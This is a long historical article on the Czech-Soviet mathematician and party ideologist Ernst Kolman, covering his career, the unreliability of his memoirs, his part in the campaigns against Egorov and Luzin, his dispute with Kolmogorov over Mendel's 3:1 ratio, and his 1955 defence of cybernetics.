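# Ernst (Arnošt) Kolman: mathematician, Soviet ideologist and defender of cybernetics

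## Kolman's life from Prague to Stockholm, and how we know about it

Ernst Kolman (6 December 1892 – 22 January 1979) was a Czech mathematician and philosopher who spent most of his working life in the service of the Soviet Communist Party. Historians of mathematics remember him for attacking leading Soviet mathematicians, including Dmitri Egorov and Nikolai Luzin, on the party's behalf in the 1930s. According to Zusmanovich's *Mathematicians going east* (2018), a survey of the mathematicians who emigrated to Russia before and during the Second World War, some called him "a dark angel of Soviet mathematics". Historians of computing know him for publishing a defence of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, in 1955. Soviet writers had until then condemned the field as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Kolman also fell out with the party, which jailed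 him in 1948 and which he left for good in 1976.

Much of the published account of Kolman's life comes from Kolman himself, who was not a careful witness. The closest check on it is by the mathematician Yury Neretin, whose long history of Moscow mathematics, *Nikolay Luzin, his students, adversaries, and defenders* (2017), compares each post Kolman said he held with congress records, city directories and lists of party officials. The records support some of these claims. Several of the grander ones are either contradicted by records or supported only by Kolman's word.

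### Prague, captivity and the Bolsheviks

Kolman grew up in a Jewish family in Prague, then part of Austria-Hungary. He studied mathematics and electrical engineering, according to Struik's encyclopedia entry *Kolman, Arnošt*, and in 1913 began work as a computing assistant at the Prague observatory, doing calculations for the astronomers. The city's Charles University had split into Czech and German universities in 1882. Albert Einstein held a chair at the German university from spring 1911 to summer 1912, and Kolman, then eighteen or nineteen, went to his lectures.

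His given name was Arnošt. According to Mácha (2017), *Arnošt Kolman and Bertrand Russell at the 1948 International Congress of Philosophy*, he took up the German form, Ernst, as a prisoner of war in Russia. In Russian he became Ernest. The library catalogue IxTheo, under *Kolʹman, Ėrnest 1892-1979*, gives his patronymic, the middle name that Russians form from the father's first name, as both Natanovič and Jaromirovič, which would make his father either Natan or Jaromír. Natanovič suits a Jewish family and Jaromirovič looks like a Slavic substitute, though that is a guess. The entry also dates his death to 22 February 1979, which must be a mistake for January, because The New York Times printed his obituary on 26 January.

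Kolman fought in the Austro-Hungarian army until the Russians captured him in 1915. Zusmanovich leaves him out of the main survey because he had not chosen to go to Russia. The Russian authorities arrested him for socialist propaganda, and he went free only after the October Revolution of 1917, when the Bolsheviks, Lenin's revolutionary party, took power. He joined the party in 1918. By his own account, two prominent Bolsheviks, Nikolai Bukharin and Rozalia Zemlyachka, recommended him for membership that April.

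Kolman's reasons for converting are harder to document than the date. His early interests went beyond socialism. The extract from his memoirs that a Czech literary weekly printed as *Vzpomínky* (1995) touches on his attitude to Jewish nationalism and his work as a translator of Hebrew and German. But captivity and a Russian jail had put him among revolutionaries when they won, and he wrote that by the end of 1917 he was on a committee of socialist prisoners of war.

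From 1918 to 1920 he served in the Red Army. By his own account, he ran a school for party workers in the 5th Army, on the Eastern Front, and then a section of its political department that dealt with foreigners. In 1920 he moved to the Comintern (Communist International), which Moscow had founded in 1919 to direct the world's communist parties and which also sent agents abroad to work underground. In 1921 he went to Germany, where the Bolsheviks most hoped for the next revolution. According to *Immigration of Mathematicians to the USSR before the Great Patriotic War* (Odinets, 2019), the German authorities arrested him and later exchanged him. The sources give slightly different dates. Struik puts the illegal work in 1921–22 and again in 1926, while Kolman wrote of a prison in Düsseldorf, a return to the Soviet Union in 1923 and a further trip afterwards.

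### How the party supervised science

Kolman's Moscow career is hard to understand without knowing how the Communist Party came to govern subjects like mathematics. A Soviet university or research institute answered both to a ministry or academy and to a district, city or national party committee, which watched over its work. Each large committee had a department for agitation and propaganda ("agitprop"), which handled education and ideas in general. During the 1930s, separate science departments took over part of its work. Their officials monitored the work of institutes and learned societies, rather than doing research, and reported to the secretaries who ran the committee.

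A mathematician's trip abroad could require approval from the Politburo, the party's highest body. Luzin needed permission from both the secretariat of the party's Central Committee and the Politburo to attend the International Congress of Mathematicians, which was to open in Zürich on 5 September 1932. The secretariat approved the trip on 23 August, and the Politburo confirmed the decision two days later. Neretin quotes a letter in which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov passed on a colleague's story of what happened next. According to the colleague, the Moscow party committee called Luzin in on 31 August and told him to go, and he answered that it was too late. On 3 September the committee called him in again and told him to take an aeroplane.

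The party also judged scientific work against a philosophy, dialectical materialism, which holds that reality is matter developing through contradictions and that science, properly done, agrees with this. Its test of truth is practice. According to Mácha and Zouhar (2020), in *Arnošt Kolman's Critique of Mathematical Fetishism*, Kolman held that accepting practice as the sole criterion of truth means accepting that reality is material, and that anything else is idealism. Idealism, the view that mind or ideas come before matter, was therefore a philosophical error and, in Soviet usage, also a political accusation. Neutrality was no defence, since Lenin had argued in *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* that philosophers who tried to stay neutral between matter and mind ended up as idealists anyway. Pure mathematics was unusually vulnerable to the charge because its objects are not material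 and much of it had no known practical use.

### The Moscow posts

Kolman entered this apparatus in 1924 as head of agitprop in Zamoskvorechye, a district of Moscow, and soon afterwards ran political education for the whole province. From 1925 to 1929 he managed the publishing house Moskovsky rabochy ("Moscow Worker"). He wrote that in August 1929 he moved to the Central Committee's agitprop department, where his job was to follow ideological problems in the natural sciences and the institutes that worked on them.

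Kolman rose to real prominence in early 1931, when he replaced the mathematician and Arctic explorer Otto Schmidt as head of the Communist Academy's association of natural-science institutes. The Communist Academy was the party's own research body, separate from the much older Academy of Sciences. Neretin, no admirer of Kolman, calls the position "quite serious" for 1931, though the association closed in 1932. Kolman was also an editor of *Under the Banner of Marxism*, the leading Soviet philosophical journal, from 1929 to 1943. He travelled to London in 1931 with the Soviet delegation to a congress on the history of science, and led the Soviet delegation to Zürich in 1932.

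In 1936 he took over the science department of the Moscow city committee. Kutateladze, in *The Tragedy of Mathematics in Russia*, and Neretin both describe him as its head, though some accounts say he was deputy head. He lost the job about a year later, in May or June 1937, as Stalin's purges reached their height, and was unemployed for a year. He then worked as an inspector of higher education, and in March 1939 he joined the Institute of Philosophy of the Academy of Sciences, where he later headed the section on dialectical materialism. During the war Kolman, who had been a prisoner of war himself a generation earlier, did political work among enemy prisoners.

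Later historians have called Kolman one of the main ideologists of Stalin's time. Neretin doubts this, citing the record of the Academy's 1936 inquiry into Luzin. At the inquiry, Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, an old comrade of Lenin's and a vice-president of the Academy, angrily asked Luzin who could believe that a Soviet academician was afraid of people like Kolman. A rebuke in a heated meeting is weak evidence of Kolman's rank, and Krzhizhanovsky had reasons to play down Luzin's fears. Still, the remark fits a career spent one or two levels below the people who made the decisions.

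### Prison, and the disputed dates after it

In 1945 Kolman returned to Prague, where he taught at the university and headed the propaganda department of the Czechoslovak Communist Party's Central Committee. The communists took full power in February 1948. That autumn, after he criticised the party in print, he was arrested and sent to the Lubyanka, the secret police prison in Moscow.

Accounts disagree about when Kolman was released. Mácha puts it after Stalin's death in March 1953, Struik in 1952, and Neretin at the beginning of 1952. Early 1952 is almost certainly right, because Mácha also writes that Kolman spent "more than three years" in the Lubyanka. Three years and a few months from the autumn of 1948 would end in the winter of 1951–52, while a release after Stalin's death would mean he was held for nearly four and a half years.

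Sources also differ on where he worked next. He first taught mathematics at an automotive engineering institute in Moscow, a job that Struik's list of posts omits, and then moved to the Academy's Institute for the History of Science and Technology, where he was working when he took up cybernetics in the mid-1950s. Some accounts place him at the Institute of Philosophy in those years. The error probably comes from his 1939–45 post there or from his next appointment, as director of the *Czechoslovak* Academy's Institute of Philosophy.

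That appointment took him back to Prague. Struik dates the directorship to 1959–62 and Neretin dates the stay to 1959–63. Both can be right if Kolman stayed in the city for some months after leaving the institute. Some accounts put his return in 1958, but 1959 is better supported. After his time in Prague, he retired to Moscow on a pension and kept publishing on logic and the history of mathematics. In *Arnošt Kolman* (1972), a philosophical portrait written while Kolman was living in Moscow, Kovaly judged that he had been a Stalinist for most of his life, had turned against Stalinist dogma after prison and the party congress of 1956, and had always stayed within Marxism. In 1976 Kolman sought asylum in Sweden and resigned from the party in an open letter to its leader, Leonid Brezhnev. He died in Stockholm at 86.

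### What the memoirs are worth

Kolman wrote his memoirs in Russian in the 1970s. A German edition, *Die verirrte Generation* (roughly "the generation that went astray"), came out in Frankfurt in 1979, the year he died. A Russian edition followed in New York in 1982 and a Czech one in 2005. The memoirs are the only continuous account of his life, so nearly every biographical sketch relies on them, directly or indirectly.

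Neretin found "obvious bragging" in what Kolman wrote about the 1920s and 1930s. Kolman wrote that in December 1919, in newly captured Omsk, he enrolled the Czech writer Jaroslav Hašek, later the author of *The Good Soldier Švejk*, in the army section for foreigners that he had just begun to run. Hašek's biographers say Hašek himself had been running that section since September. Kolman also recalled that in 1924, as a district official, he used to send a former leather worker named Lazar Kaganovich to give talks in factories, and had to choose the audiences carefully because Kaganovich's Russian was still rough. But Kaganovich had headed a department of the Central Committee since 1922, and he became one of its secretaries in June 1924. Kolman claimed, too, that he had sat on the editorial commission of a party congress in 1930, but the printed record does not list him among the commission's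 members.

His account of his time at the Central Committee has the same problem. Kolman named Vilhelm Knorin as one of his chiefs there after August 1929, but Knorin had left the department in 1927. He said he stood in for another chief, who was ill, at a meeting with Vyacheslav Molotov, but Kolman is not on the list of deputies that Neretin consulted. The colleague he described as his counterpart for the social sciences was in fact head of the science sector, so presumably his boss.

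Moving a date by a year or two would not fix these stories, since Kolman was still running the publishing house when Knorin left. Neretin allows that a man past eighty can misremember, but the errors tend to place Kolman above famous men, or closer to them than he was. Neretin detests Kolman and calls him an "unsinkable adventurer", which is a reason to read the commentary with some reserve, but his checks rest on documents that anyone can look up. Some of these checks support Kolman. A Moscow directory confirms his job at the publishing house, and his attendance at the London congress is certain. His claim to have been a delegate to the Third Congress of Soviets in January 1918 remains open, because the congress's published record does not list the delegates.

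Kolman's memoirs are more reliable on later events that other people witnessed. Mácha compared his account of a 1948 philosophy congress, where he clashed with Bertrand Russell, with the reports of others who were there. The accounts roughly match, but Kolman wrote that Russell toured Europe that year to demand a preventive atomic war. The tour was in 1947, and Russell did not think he had advocated such a war. The memoirs are therefore usable for the order of Kolman's jobs and for events with other witnesses, but they are poor evidence for his rank or his private dealings with prominent people.

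The Reuters obituary of January 1979 called Kolman a "confidant of Lenin and pupil of Einstein" (and got his age wrong by a year). He was Einstein's pupil in a weak sense, having attended his lectures as a student during the roughly three semesters Einstein taught in Prague. The claim about Lenin rests on Kolman's recollection of meeting him at a May Day demonstration and visiting him at home afterwards. Mácha writes that Kolman worked with Lenin and especially with his wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, but cites no document for it. Kolman also had little time to become Lenin's friend. He was with the army until the autumn of 1920 and in Germany from 1921, and by the time he returned in 1923 Lenin was an invalid. It is quite possible that they met a few times, but calling Kolman a confidant goes well beyond the evidence.

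Kolman's own publications are more reliable evidence, because their dates and wording are fixed, though Neretin knew of no bibliography of them and no research devoted to him. They do not settle whether he was much of a mathematician. Zusmanovich credits him with "a couple of genuine and interesting mathematical papers". Neretin found two unrefereed talks at the Zürich congress and one 1937 article on ways of dividing up a circle. Neretin tried to follow the article and could not, but allowed that it might be sound.

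The remaining evidence comes from Soviet archives, which began to open around 1989. They held a confidential letter of 1931 in which Kolman wrote about Luzin, and the full minutes of the 1936 inquiry, which Russian historians published at the end of the 1990s. Some gaps are probably permanent. In the papers of the Moscow Mathematical Society, the historians Sergei Demidov and Svetlana Petrova found that someone had torn out every page on the meetings where members might have discussed Egorov's arrest and the reorganisation of the society that followed.

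## Kolman as political overseer of Soviet mathematics, 1930–1940

In the 1930s Kolman accused one mathematician after another of separating mathematics from the material world. He called this "mathematical fetishism".

### Mathematical fetishism

Kolman took the idea from Karl Marx. In *Capital*, Marx distinguished between what a commodity is useful for and what it will fetch in exchange. A coat keeps its owner warm, and it can also be traded for a certain amount of linen. Marx used the term "commodity fetishism" for the way people in a market come to treat the coat's exchange value as a natural property of the coat, unrelated to its usefulness.

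Kolman applied the argument to quantities. In Mácha and Zouhar's reconstruction, his version has two steps. People first abstract a number or a form from real things and treat it as existing by itself. They then declare these abstractions to be the true reality, whose principles govern everything else. Kolman thought the ancient Pythagoreans, who held that all things are number, had done this. He traced their belief to trade, which required people to express goods as numbers.

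*Hegel and Mathematics*, a 1931 essay that Kolman wrote with Sofya Yanovskaya, a philosopher of mathematics and frequent ally, contains an early form of the argument. They praised Hegel for resisting the worship of quantity, which they considered "only a reflection of the abstract money-trading relations of the bourgeois order". Kolman also complained in the essay that Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, by trying to derive mathematics from logic, had reduced it to a colossal tautology that could add nothing to knowledge.

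Kolman fully worked out the political conclusion only in his books of 1947–48. He argued that if philosophers may describe facts but never explain them, they can only analyse language logically. The laws of logic must then hold before any fact and for every fact, so they become the permanent framework of the world. Kolman thought that people who believed in such a framework, which history could not change, would more easily accept the existing social order as permanent too.

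Mácha and Zouhar, who are sympathetic to Kolman, concede that this last step is at most plausible. It is a historical claim, and some of the history goes against it. Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath, two of the logical positivists he had in mind, were close to Marxism themselves. The French philosopher Alain Badiou holds that the science of being simply is mathematics, and he defends revolution. Carnap also regarded logic as a set of conventions, which is hard to square with the charge that he mistook it for the structure of the world. (Mácha and Zouhar reply that his conventions must rest in the end on principles that are not conventional.)

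A simpler objection is that even if people first learned to think about number by trading, that would not make any theorem false. The doctrine also offered no way to tell a fetishist's theorem from a materialist's. In *Mathematics and Politics in the Soviet Union from 1928 to 1953*, which draws partly on his memories as a student in Leningrad, Lorentz (2002) noted that the people who demanded dialectical materialism in mathematical research gave no examples of how to use it.

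Since nearly all pure mathematicians treat their objects as if they existed independently, Kolman could bring the charge of idealism against almost anyone, but he did so selectively. Lorentz points out that Kolman accused Luzin but spared Luzin's former student Pavel Aleksandrov, whose topology was just as abstract, and suspects that he did not want to offend influential people. Kolman also ridiculed a book on imaginary numbers by the priest and mathematician Pavel Florensky as "mathematics in the service of priestcraft", according to *Pavel Florensky and his world* (2023). In "Sabotage in Science", a 1931 article in the party journal *Bolshevik*, he found harmful errors in the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*'s entries on probability and waves, and even in its short biographies of Galileo and Gauss.

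### Egorov's removal

Dmitri Egorov, who had taught Luzin, was the chief organiser of mathematics in Moscow and had been president of the Moscow Mathematical Society since 1923. He was deeply religious and openly distrusted the party. In June 1930 the first all-Union congress of mathematicians met in Kharkov at almost the same time as a party congress in Moscow, and activists led by Otto Schmidt proposed sending the party a telegram of greetings. Egorov refused to add the society's name. The secret police arrested him that September, and he died in Kazan a year later.

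Lorentz presents Egorov's arrest as the party's response to the telegram. Neretin, in *Nikolay Luzin, his students, adversaries, and defenders*, is fairly confident that the arrest had nothing to do with Egorov's professional life, so his religion is perhaps the likelier reason.

The society's president, Egorov, was now an alleged counter-revolutionary. On 21 November 1930 five younger members, calling themselves an "initiative group", issued a declaration that praised the secret police and denounced him. Four of them, Lazar Lyusternik, Lev Shnirelman, Alexander Gelfond and Lev Pontryagin, were among the best mathematicians of their generation. The group took over the society and made Kolman president. In *The 1936 Luzin affair*, a review of the published documents, Smithies writes that the society "saved its skin" by censuring Egorov and electing Kolman. The danger seems to have been real,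 since the mathematical society in Leningrad collapsed after a similar campaign and nobody managed to revive it until 1959.

Kolman's role in this is less clear. Adolf Yushkevich, a historian of mathematics who later worked alongside him, thought Kolman had very likely advised on the declaration. Neretin objects that Yushkevich gave no argument for this and that the text does not read like Kolman's work. Kolman named Egorov as an enemy in "Sabotage in Science", but Egorov was already under arrest by then. Lorentz says, without citing a document, that Kolman organised the attacks on Egorov. The evidence shows that Kolman joined in and benefited, but not that he brought about the arrest.

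As president, Kolman planned more than he achieved. In June 1931 he led a conference on planning mathematics, which recommended that technical institutes identify problems and pass them to applied mathematicians, with pure mathematicians taking them up last. According to Lorentz, the state built the research institutes the conference asked for, and more, but never took away mathematicians' freedom to choose their subjects. Kolman founded a journal, *Mathematical Science for Proletarian Cadres*, which lasted one issue. For the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, whose mathematics section he now edited, he and Yanovskaya wrote an entry on "Differential" that was about four-fifths Marx, Engels and Lenin. Luzin's ordinary mathematical article on differential calculus followed it and was about three times as long.

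Aleksandrov took over the society in May 1932 and led it for 32 years. In June Alexei Stetsky, a member of the party's Central Committee, attacked Kolman in *Pravda*, the party's main newspaper.

### The case against Luzin

Nikolai Luzin had founded the Moscow school of set theory and the theory of functions, and most of the city's leading mathematicians had been his students. Luzin left the university after Egorov's arrest and took refuge at the Central Aero-Hydrodynamic Institute, where engineers and mathematicians worked on aircraft.

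Kolman tried to dislodge Luzin. His letter of 22 February 1931, marked "secret" and printed in full by Neretin, reported that Luzin had refused to sign an appeal to foreign scientists about a recent political trial and had left the university in protest at its reorganisation. Kolman wrote that Luzin worked on the most abstract part of set theory, boasted of never having solved a concrete equation, and could therefore be of little use to aviation. He added that Luzin had stayed in Paris with the mathematician Émile Borel, an active collaborator of the French war ministry, and in 1931 this amounted to a hint of espionage.

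Kolman accused Luzin of "militant idealism" and quoted as proof his remark that the sequence of natural numbers was apparently not fully objective but a "function of the head" of whichever mathematician was discussing it. Intuitionist mathematicians, who accept only what the mind can construct, held similar views. Luzin had added that some problems of arithmetic were apparently unsolvable in an absolute sense. Kolman counted this against him the same year that Kurt Gödel published his proof that any consistent formal system of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute.

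The letter also named the physicist Nikolai Kasterin, who soon left the institute. Luzin stayed, probably because the institute's scientific head, Sergei Chaplygin, protected him. Smithies writes that Kolman's denunciation also kept Luzin from the Zürich congress of 1932, but the Politburo eventually approved the trip.

By 1936 Luzin headed the mathematical group of the Academy of Sciences and was in effect the country's senior mathematician. On 27 June he published a newspaper article praising the standard of mathematics at a Moscow school. On 2 July *Pravda* printed a reply accusing him of false praise that would harm the school. The next day it printed a much longer, unsigned article, "On Enemies in Soviet Masks". Its author accused Luzin of praising weak work, of sending his best papers abroad and only second-rate ones to Soviet journals, and of claiming his pupils' results as his own.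 The author also accused him of keeping able young candidates out of the Academy and of still holding the reactionary ideas of tsarist Moscow.

The Academy set up a commission under Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, which met five times between 7 and 15 July. Kolman was not a member. Aleksandrov, Lyusternik, Shnirelman and Alexander Khinchin, all former students of Luzin, spoke against him, and Kolmogorov came to one meeting. Sergei Bernstein defended Luzin from the start. Luzin said he had sent his theoretical papers abroad because Soviet newspapers had printed Kolman's statements that such work was harmful. On 11 July Sergei Sobolev raised the possibility of expelling Luzin, and the commission adopted a statement that his recent activity had harmed Soviet science and the Soviet Union. This wording was dangerous because the Academy's charter allowed it to expel a member who harmed the state, and Lorentz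 thinks the secret police would have become involved next.

Two days later the mood had changed completely. Krzhizhanovsky told the members that there was "advice" to put the charges in academic language, and they dropped the harshest phrases. Both Lorentz and Smithies attribute the advice to Stalin. There is no evidence of a written order from him, and Kutateladze says only that some historians believe he gave an oral one. Stalin's involvement is a reasonable inference, since few others could have reversed a *Pravda* campaign in two days.

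The commission found Luzin's conduct unworthy of an academician and gave him a warning. He lost his university post and his administrative power but kept his membership of the Academy. Kutateladze describes him as an outcast for the remaining fourteen years of his life, but the later jobs listed in Neretin suggest otherwise. Luzin ran a department at the Academy's institute of automation, returned to the Steklov Institute of mathematics in the 1940s, and received a state decoration in 1945. Still, the Academy did not reverse its 1936 decision until 2012.

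### Who was behind the campaign

Historians have argued over Kolman's part in this since 1989, mixing the question of who wrote the 3 July article with that of who started the campaign.

The case that Kolman wrote the *Pravda* article begins with a footnote by Yushkevich. Kolman had a textbook in press, *The Subject and Method of Modern Mathematics*. One passage links Luzin to the old Moscow school of mathematics, to Orthodoxy and autocracy, and to a "fascist" updating of both. The *Pravda* article ends with nearly the same charges in the same order. The typesetters had received the textbook in April, but it was not yet on sale when *Pravda* printed the article, so the writer had either seen the manuscript or talked to Kolman. Yushkevich concluded that Kolman had very probably helped to prepare the article. According to Neretin, A. F. Levin in 1990, and later Sergei Demidov and Vladimir Esakov,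 went further and named Kolman as the author. Smithies also calls the article "almost certainly" Kolman's, but he was reviewing Demidov and Esakov's work and adds no new evidence.

Neretin accepts that the passage goes back to Kolman but doubts that Kolman wrote the article, for two reasons. Kolman had been printing the same accusations since 1931, so anyone could have borrowed them. The article also contains almost no philosophy, which Kolman rarely left out of his writing. The first part looks like the work of a mathematician, or of a journalist using a mathematician's notes, and the abuse at the end looks like Kolman's phrases with the philosophy removed. These are judgements of style, and the linguistic comparison Neretin suggests might overturn them. For now, it is more likely that Kolman supplied some of the language than that he wrote the piece.

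On the second question, Yushkevich went much further in 1991 than in 1989. He wrote that Kolman had supervised the affair from the beginning and that nothing would have happened without his approval. He also reported that Kolman, whose memory was excellent, had always insisted that he remembered nothing definite about it. Kolman may well have been hiding something, but that would not show how large his part was. Neretin compared Yushkevich's two articles and found that the second gave Kolman a larger role and dropped a sentence about Aleksandrov's bad relations with Luzin. Yushkevich, who was thirty in 1936, had friends among Luzin's accusers, which gave him a motive to blame an outsider whom nobody would defend.

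Evidence that the attack began among mathematicians dates from June 1935, a year before the *Pravda* article, when Luzin wrote to the Polish mathematician Wacław Sierpiński that Aleksandrov hoped to enter the Academy by having Luzin removed. Kutateladze also quotes a story from the family of Pyotr Novikov, another of Luzin's students, that Aleksandrov had sent a letter about Luzin's misdeeds to Gavriil Khvorostin, a university rector in Saratov with friends in the Central Committee. Novikov and his friends had partly guessed the rest of the story, so it is weak evidence by itself, but together with the letter to Sierpiński it makes Aleksandrov the most likely instigator. He does not seem to have wanted a political case, since he twice told the commission that there was no evidence of anti-Soviet statements by Luzin.

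Lev Mekhlis, the editor of *Pravda*, then made the affair a national one. On 3 July he asked Stalin for permission to widen the attack to all scientists who published abroad. Stalin answered that it could probably be allowed, which suggests that he was not carrying out a plan of his own. Kolman could not have given Mekhlis orders. Kolman's department at the Moscow party committee had, by his own account, two assistants to oversee hundreds of institutes, and Neretin shows from a city directory that the university came under a different department. Kutateladze, who blames Luzin's students more severely than anyone, still places Kolman and Mekhlis behind the scenes. That is fair to Mekhlis but probably overstates the role of Kolman, who had spent five years making Luzin an easy target before others led the attack.

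### The 3:1 ratio

Kolman's quarrel with Kolmogorov in 1940 was about genetics. Under Gregor Mendel's laws, each offspring of two hybrid plants has a three in four chance of showing the dominant form of a trait, such as purple flowers, and a one in four chance of showing the recessive form. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with strong political support, rejected these laws, and Kolman joined the attacks on geneticists at a public debate in 1939. That year one of Lysenko's followers, N. I. Ermolaeva, reported on many families of hybrid plants. The ratio of dominant to recessive forms varied widely between families, and she concluded that Mendel was wrong.

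A small example shows the mistake. If Mendel is right, a hundred families of twelve plants each should average nine dominant plants and three recessive ones, but chance will scatter the results. Only about 26 families will split exactly nine to three. About 68 will have eight, nine or ten dominant plants, and about three will have no recessive plants. Anyone who inspects the families one at a time will find many apparent exceptions.

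The right test is whether the scatter is as large as the law predicts. In a family of *n* plants, the standard deviation of the number of dominant plants is √(*n* × ¾ × ¼), which is 1.5 for twelve plants. Kolmogorov divided each family's departure from the expected number by its standard deviation, to make large and small families comparable, and found that the results followed the bell curve. He published the analysis in the Academy's journal *Doklady* as a new confirmation of Mendel's laws, based on data that an opponent of Mendel had collected.

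Kolman replied in the same journal, in a paper that Lysenko submitted for him. Its title asked whether statistics could prove or disprove Mendelism. The question has some merit, because a good fit to the 3:1 ratio does not show what happens inside the plant. But answering "no" would not have helped Lysenko, because Ermolaeva's case against Mendel consisted of counts and ratios and would then have proved nothing. And if statistics could settle the matter, Kolmogorov had shown that her results supported Mendel. Neretin, who says he has not read Kolman's paper, calls it nonsense.

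The argument made no practical difference. Lorentz writes that the authorities ignored Kolmogorov's paper, and Nikolai Vavilov, Lysenko's chief opponent, died in prison.

### Informing, and the loss of the Moscow post

The firmest evidence that Kolman informed on colleagues is his secret letter of February 1931, written well before the purges. The evidence for other claims is weaker. Yushkevich supposed that Kolman had reported the behaviour of Egorov and Bernstein at the Kharkov congress. Kolman may have done so, but Neretin points out that the row over the telegram was public, so the news could have spread without an informer.

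His best-documented attacks of the purge years were also public. Kolman knew how the party used accusations, and in those years a public one could do as much damage as a secret one. In the autumn of 1936 he published an article whose title linked Soviet medical biology to the "ravings" of fascism, and he attacked Solomon Levit, the director of an institute of medical genetics. The party expelled Levit, and Neretin supposes that Kolman was involved.

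In March 1937 the philosopher Alexander Maksimov attacked Kolman in *Pravda*. By Kolman's own account, the Moscow party organisation then failed to re-elect him to its committee, and he lost his post along with his seat. Gelfond and Shnirelman, who had both spoken against Luzin the year before, published a devastating review of Kolman's 1936 textbook. Smithies puts the review before his dismissal. Lorentz puts it afterwards, as do Demidov and Esakov according to Neretin, and this seems more likely. Mathematicians had never had a high opinion of Kolman, and Luzin had questioned his competence in front of the commission while Kolman still held office.

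Lorentz found the textbook pedestrian. He recalled that students in Leningrad had noticed the first letters of its chapters spelled "To my Katinka", a hidden dedication to Kolman's wife.

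## The defence of cybernetics, 1954–1955

Kolman began defending cybernetics in 1954, about two years after he left prison. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had launched the field with his book *Cybernetics* (1948), in which he argued that the same mathematics describes how machines and animals steer themselves. Both act, receive information about the result and correct what they do next, a loop engineers call feedback.

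### The campaign against cybernetics

The Soviet attacks on cybernetics began with a January 1950 cover of *Time*, which showed the Harvard Mark III computer under the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Soviet journalists were then short of material for their quota of anti-American propaganda, and in May Boris Agapov, a science editor, mocked the American excitement. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) recounts that research libraries then withdrew Wiener's book from general use, and apparently only secret military libraries kept copies. More attacks followed in 1951 and 1952. The 1954 edition of the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience".

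"Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", the best-known attack on cybernetics, appeared in 1953 in *Voprosy filosofii* ("Questions of Philosophy"), a leading Soviet journal. But its author, who signed as "Materialist", praised computers for doing in minutes or seconds what took skilled mathematicians a week, and complained about them only that the Americans used them mainly for war.

"Materialist" objected to applying the principles of computing to living things and to society. A London professor, John Young, had called the brain a giant computer with 15 billion cells in place of 23,000 valves. "Materialist" thought this treated a difference in kind as a difference in number. He also accused cyberneticists of dreaming of factories without workers, and so without strikes, and asked who would then buy the factories' goods.

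Historians disagree about whether this amounted to persecution. Krushanov (2021), in *Towards the History of Cybernetics in the USSR*, thinks the philosophers played a smaller part than legend suggests. He writes that the 1953 article had no visible consequences, and that nobody could have ordered a national campaign after Stalin died that March. He suspects the journal's new editor just wanted to mark his arrival. He also repeats a story that the dictionary entry came from the deputy of Sergei Lebedev, who designed the first Soviet computer. The story is weak evidence because it originated with another writer's unnamed informant.

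In his argument about 1953, Krushanov also leaves out the earlier attacks, which began while Stalin was alive. His case is stronger on the scale of the campaign. Peters sees the campaign as mostly routine anti-Americanism, far from the most vicious of its kind, and names nobody who lost a job over it.

### Two papers in one issue

The mathematicians began defending cybernetics before Kolman. Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's book in the secret library of a design bureau, in 1951 according to Cosmonaut's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022) and in 1952 according to Peters. He decided that it was serious science and persuaded his former teacher, Aleksei Lyapunov. Kitov drafted an article, and he and Lyapunov asked Sergei Sobolev to sign it as well. Sobolev, who had raised the possibility of expelling Luzin in 1936, was by then deputy director of the institute that worked on the atomic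 bomb. It is not clear how much of the article he wrote, but his name protected it.

Kitov and Lyapunov took the article to *Voprosy filosofii*, whose editors told them to get the party's permission. By Kitov's account, the party's science officials agreed that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but wanted some public lectures first. Peters dates the visit to the editors to 1952. That seems early, because Stalin was still alive and the press campaign was fully under way. Cosmonaut dates the start of Kitov's efforts to mid-1953, which fits the officials' answer better.

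Kolman gave his lecture in November 1954 at the Academy of Social Sciences, where the party trained its ideologists. The usual story is that the audience expected another denunciation of cybernetics and was shocked to hear a defence, and that he then went straight to a journal to have the lecture printed. The story probably goes back to Kolman himself, who described the episode in the journal *Minerva* in 1978, so it calls for the same caution as his memoirs.

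Peters says the lecture was at Moscow State University instead, but he quotes it third-hand. Kolman may have spoken in both places. The extract Peters quotes appears almost word for word in the printed article, so the lecture and the article must have been very similar.

*Voprosy filosofii* printed both papers in its fourth issue of 1955, with Kolman's immediately after the mathematicians'. A Prague journal published Czech versions of both the following year. The Czech version of Kolman's paper, *Co je to kybernetika* (1956), is a free translation that leaves out a passage on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The translator referred readers to the mathematicians' paper instead.

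The mathematicians wrote mostly as engineers. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov (1956), in *Základní rysy kybernetiky*, divided cybernetics into the statistical theory of information, the theory of computers as self-organising logical processes similar to human thought, and the theory of automatic control. Their basic principle was that a small amount of energy carrying information can direct a large amount, as when a telephone call stops a factory. They gave the formulas and described how computers and nerve cells work. They also thanked Sofya Yanovskaya, Kolman's co-author in 1931, for her comments.

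Kolman gave more space to philosophy. In *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, Gerovitch distinguishes two strategies that Soviet scientists used under political pressure. Some translated their theories into political language, and others drew a sharp line between ideology and the "objective" content of science. Kolman used the first strategy, and the mathematicians mostly used the second.

On the last page of their paper, Sobolev and colleagues presented Wiener as a sharp critic of capitalism and accused "some of our philosophers" of rejecting a science they had not tried to understand. They also suggested that the West might have deliberately spread false interpretations of cybernetics to hold back Soviet engineers.

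Kitov and Lyapunov did more for cybernetics than Kolman. They had the idea first, approached the journal and the party, and lectured for many months before he joined them. If Kitov remembered the officials' answer correctly, the party was already prepared to change its position. Kolman contributed political cover. Peters considers Kolman's article the strongest sign that the new position was defensible, because Kolman had spent decades finding ideological faults in other people's mathematics. The article was still a risk for a man just out of prison, since the dictionary entry attacking cybernetics was only months old.

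### A shared quantitative form

Kolman defined cybernetics as the study of processes that differ in nature but share a quantitative form, so that one theory can cover them. He compared it to the theory of oscillations, which applies the same mathematics to sound, light, earthquakes and electric currents. He added prices to the list, citing a letter in which Marx told Engels that he hoped to find the laws of economic crises by analysing the rise and fall of price curves.

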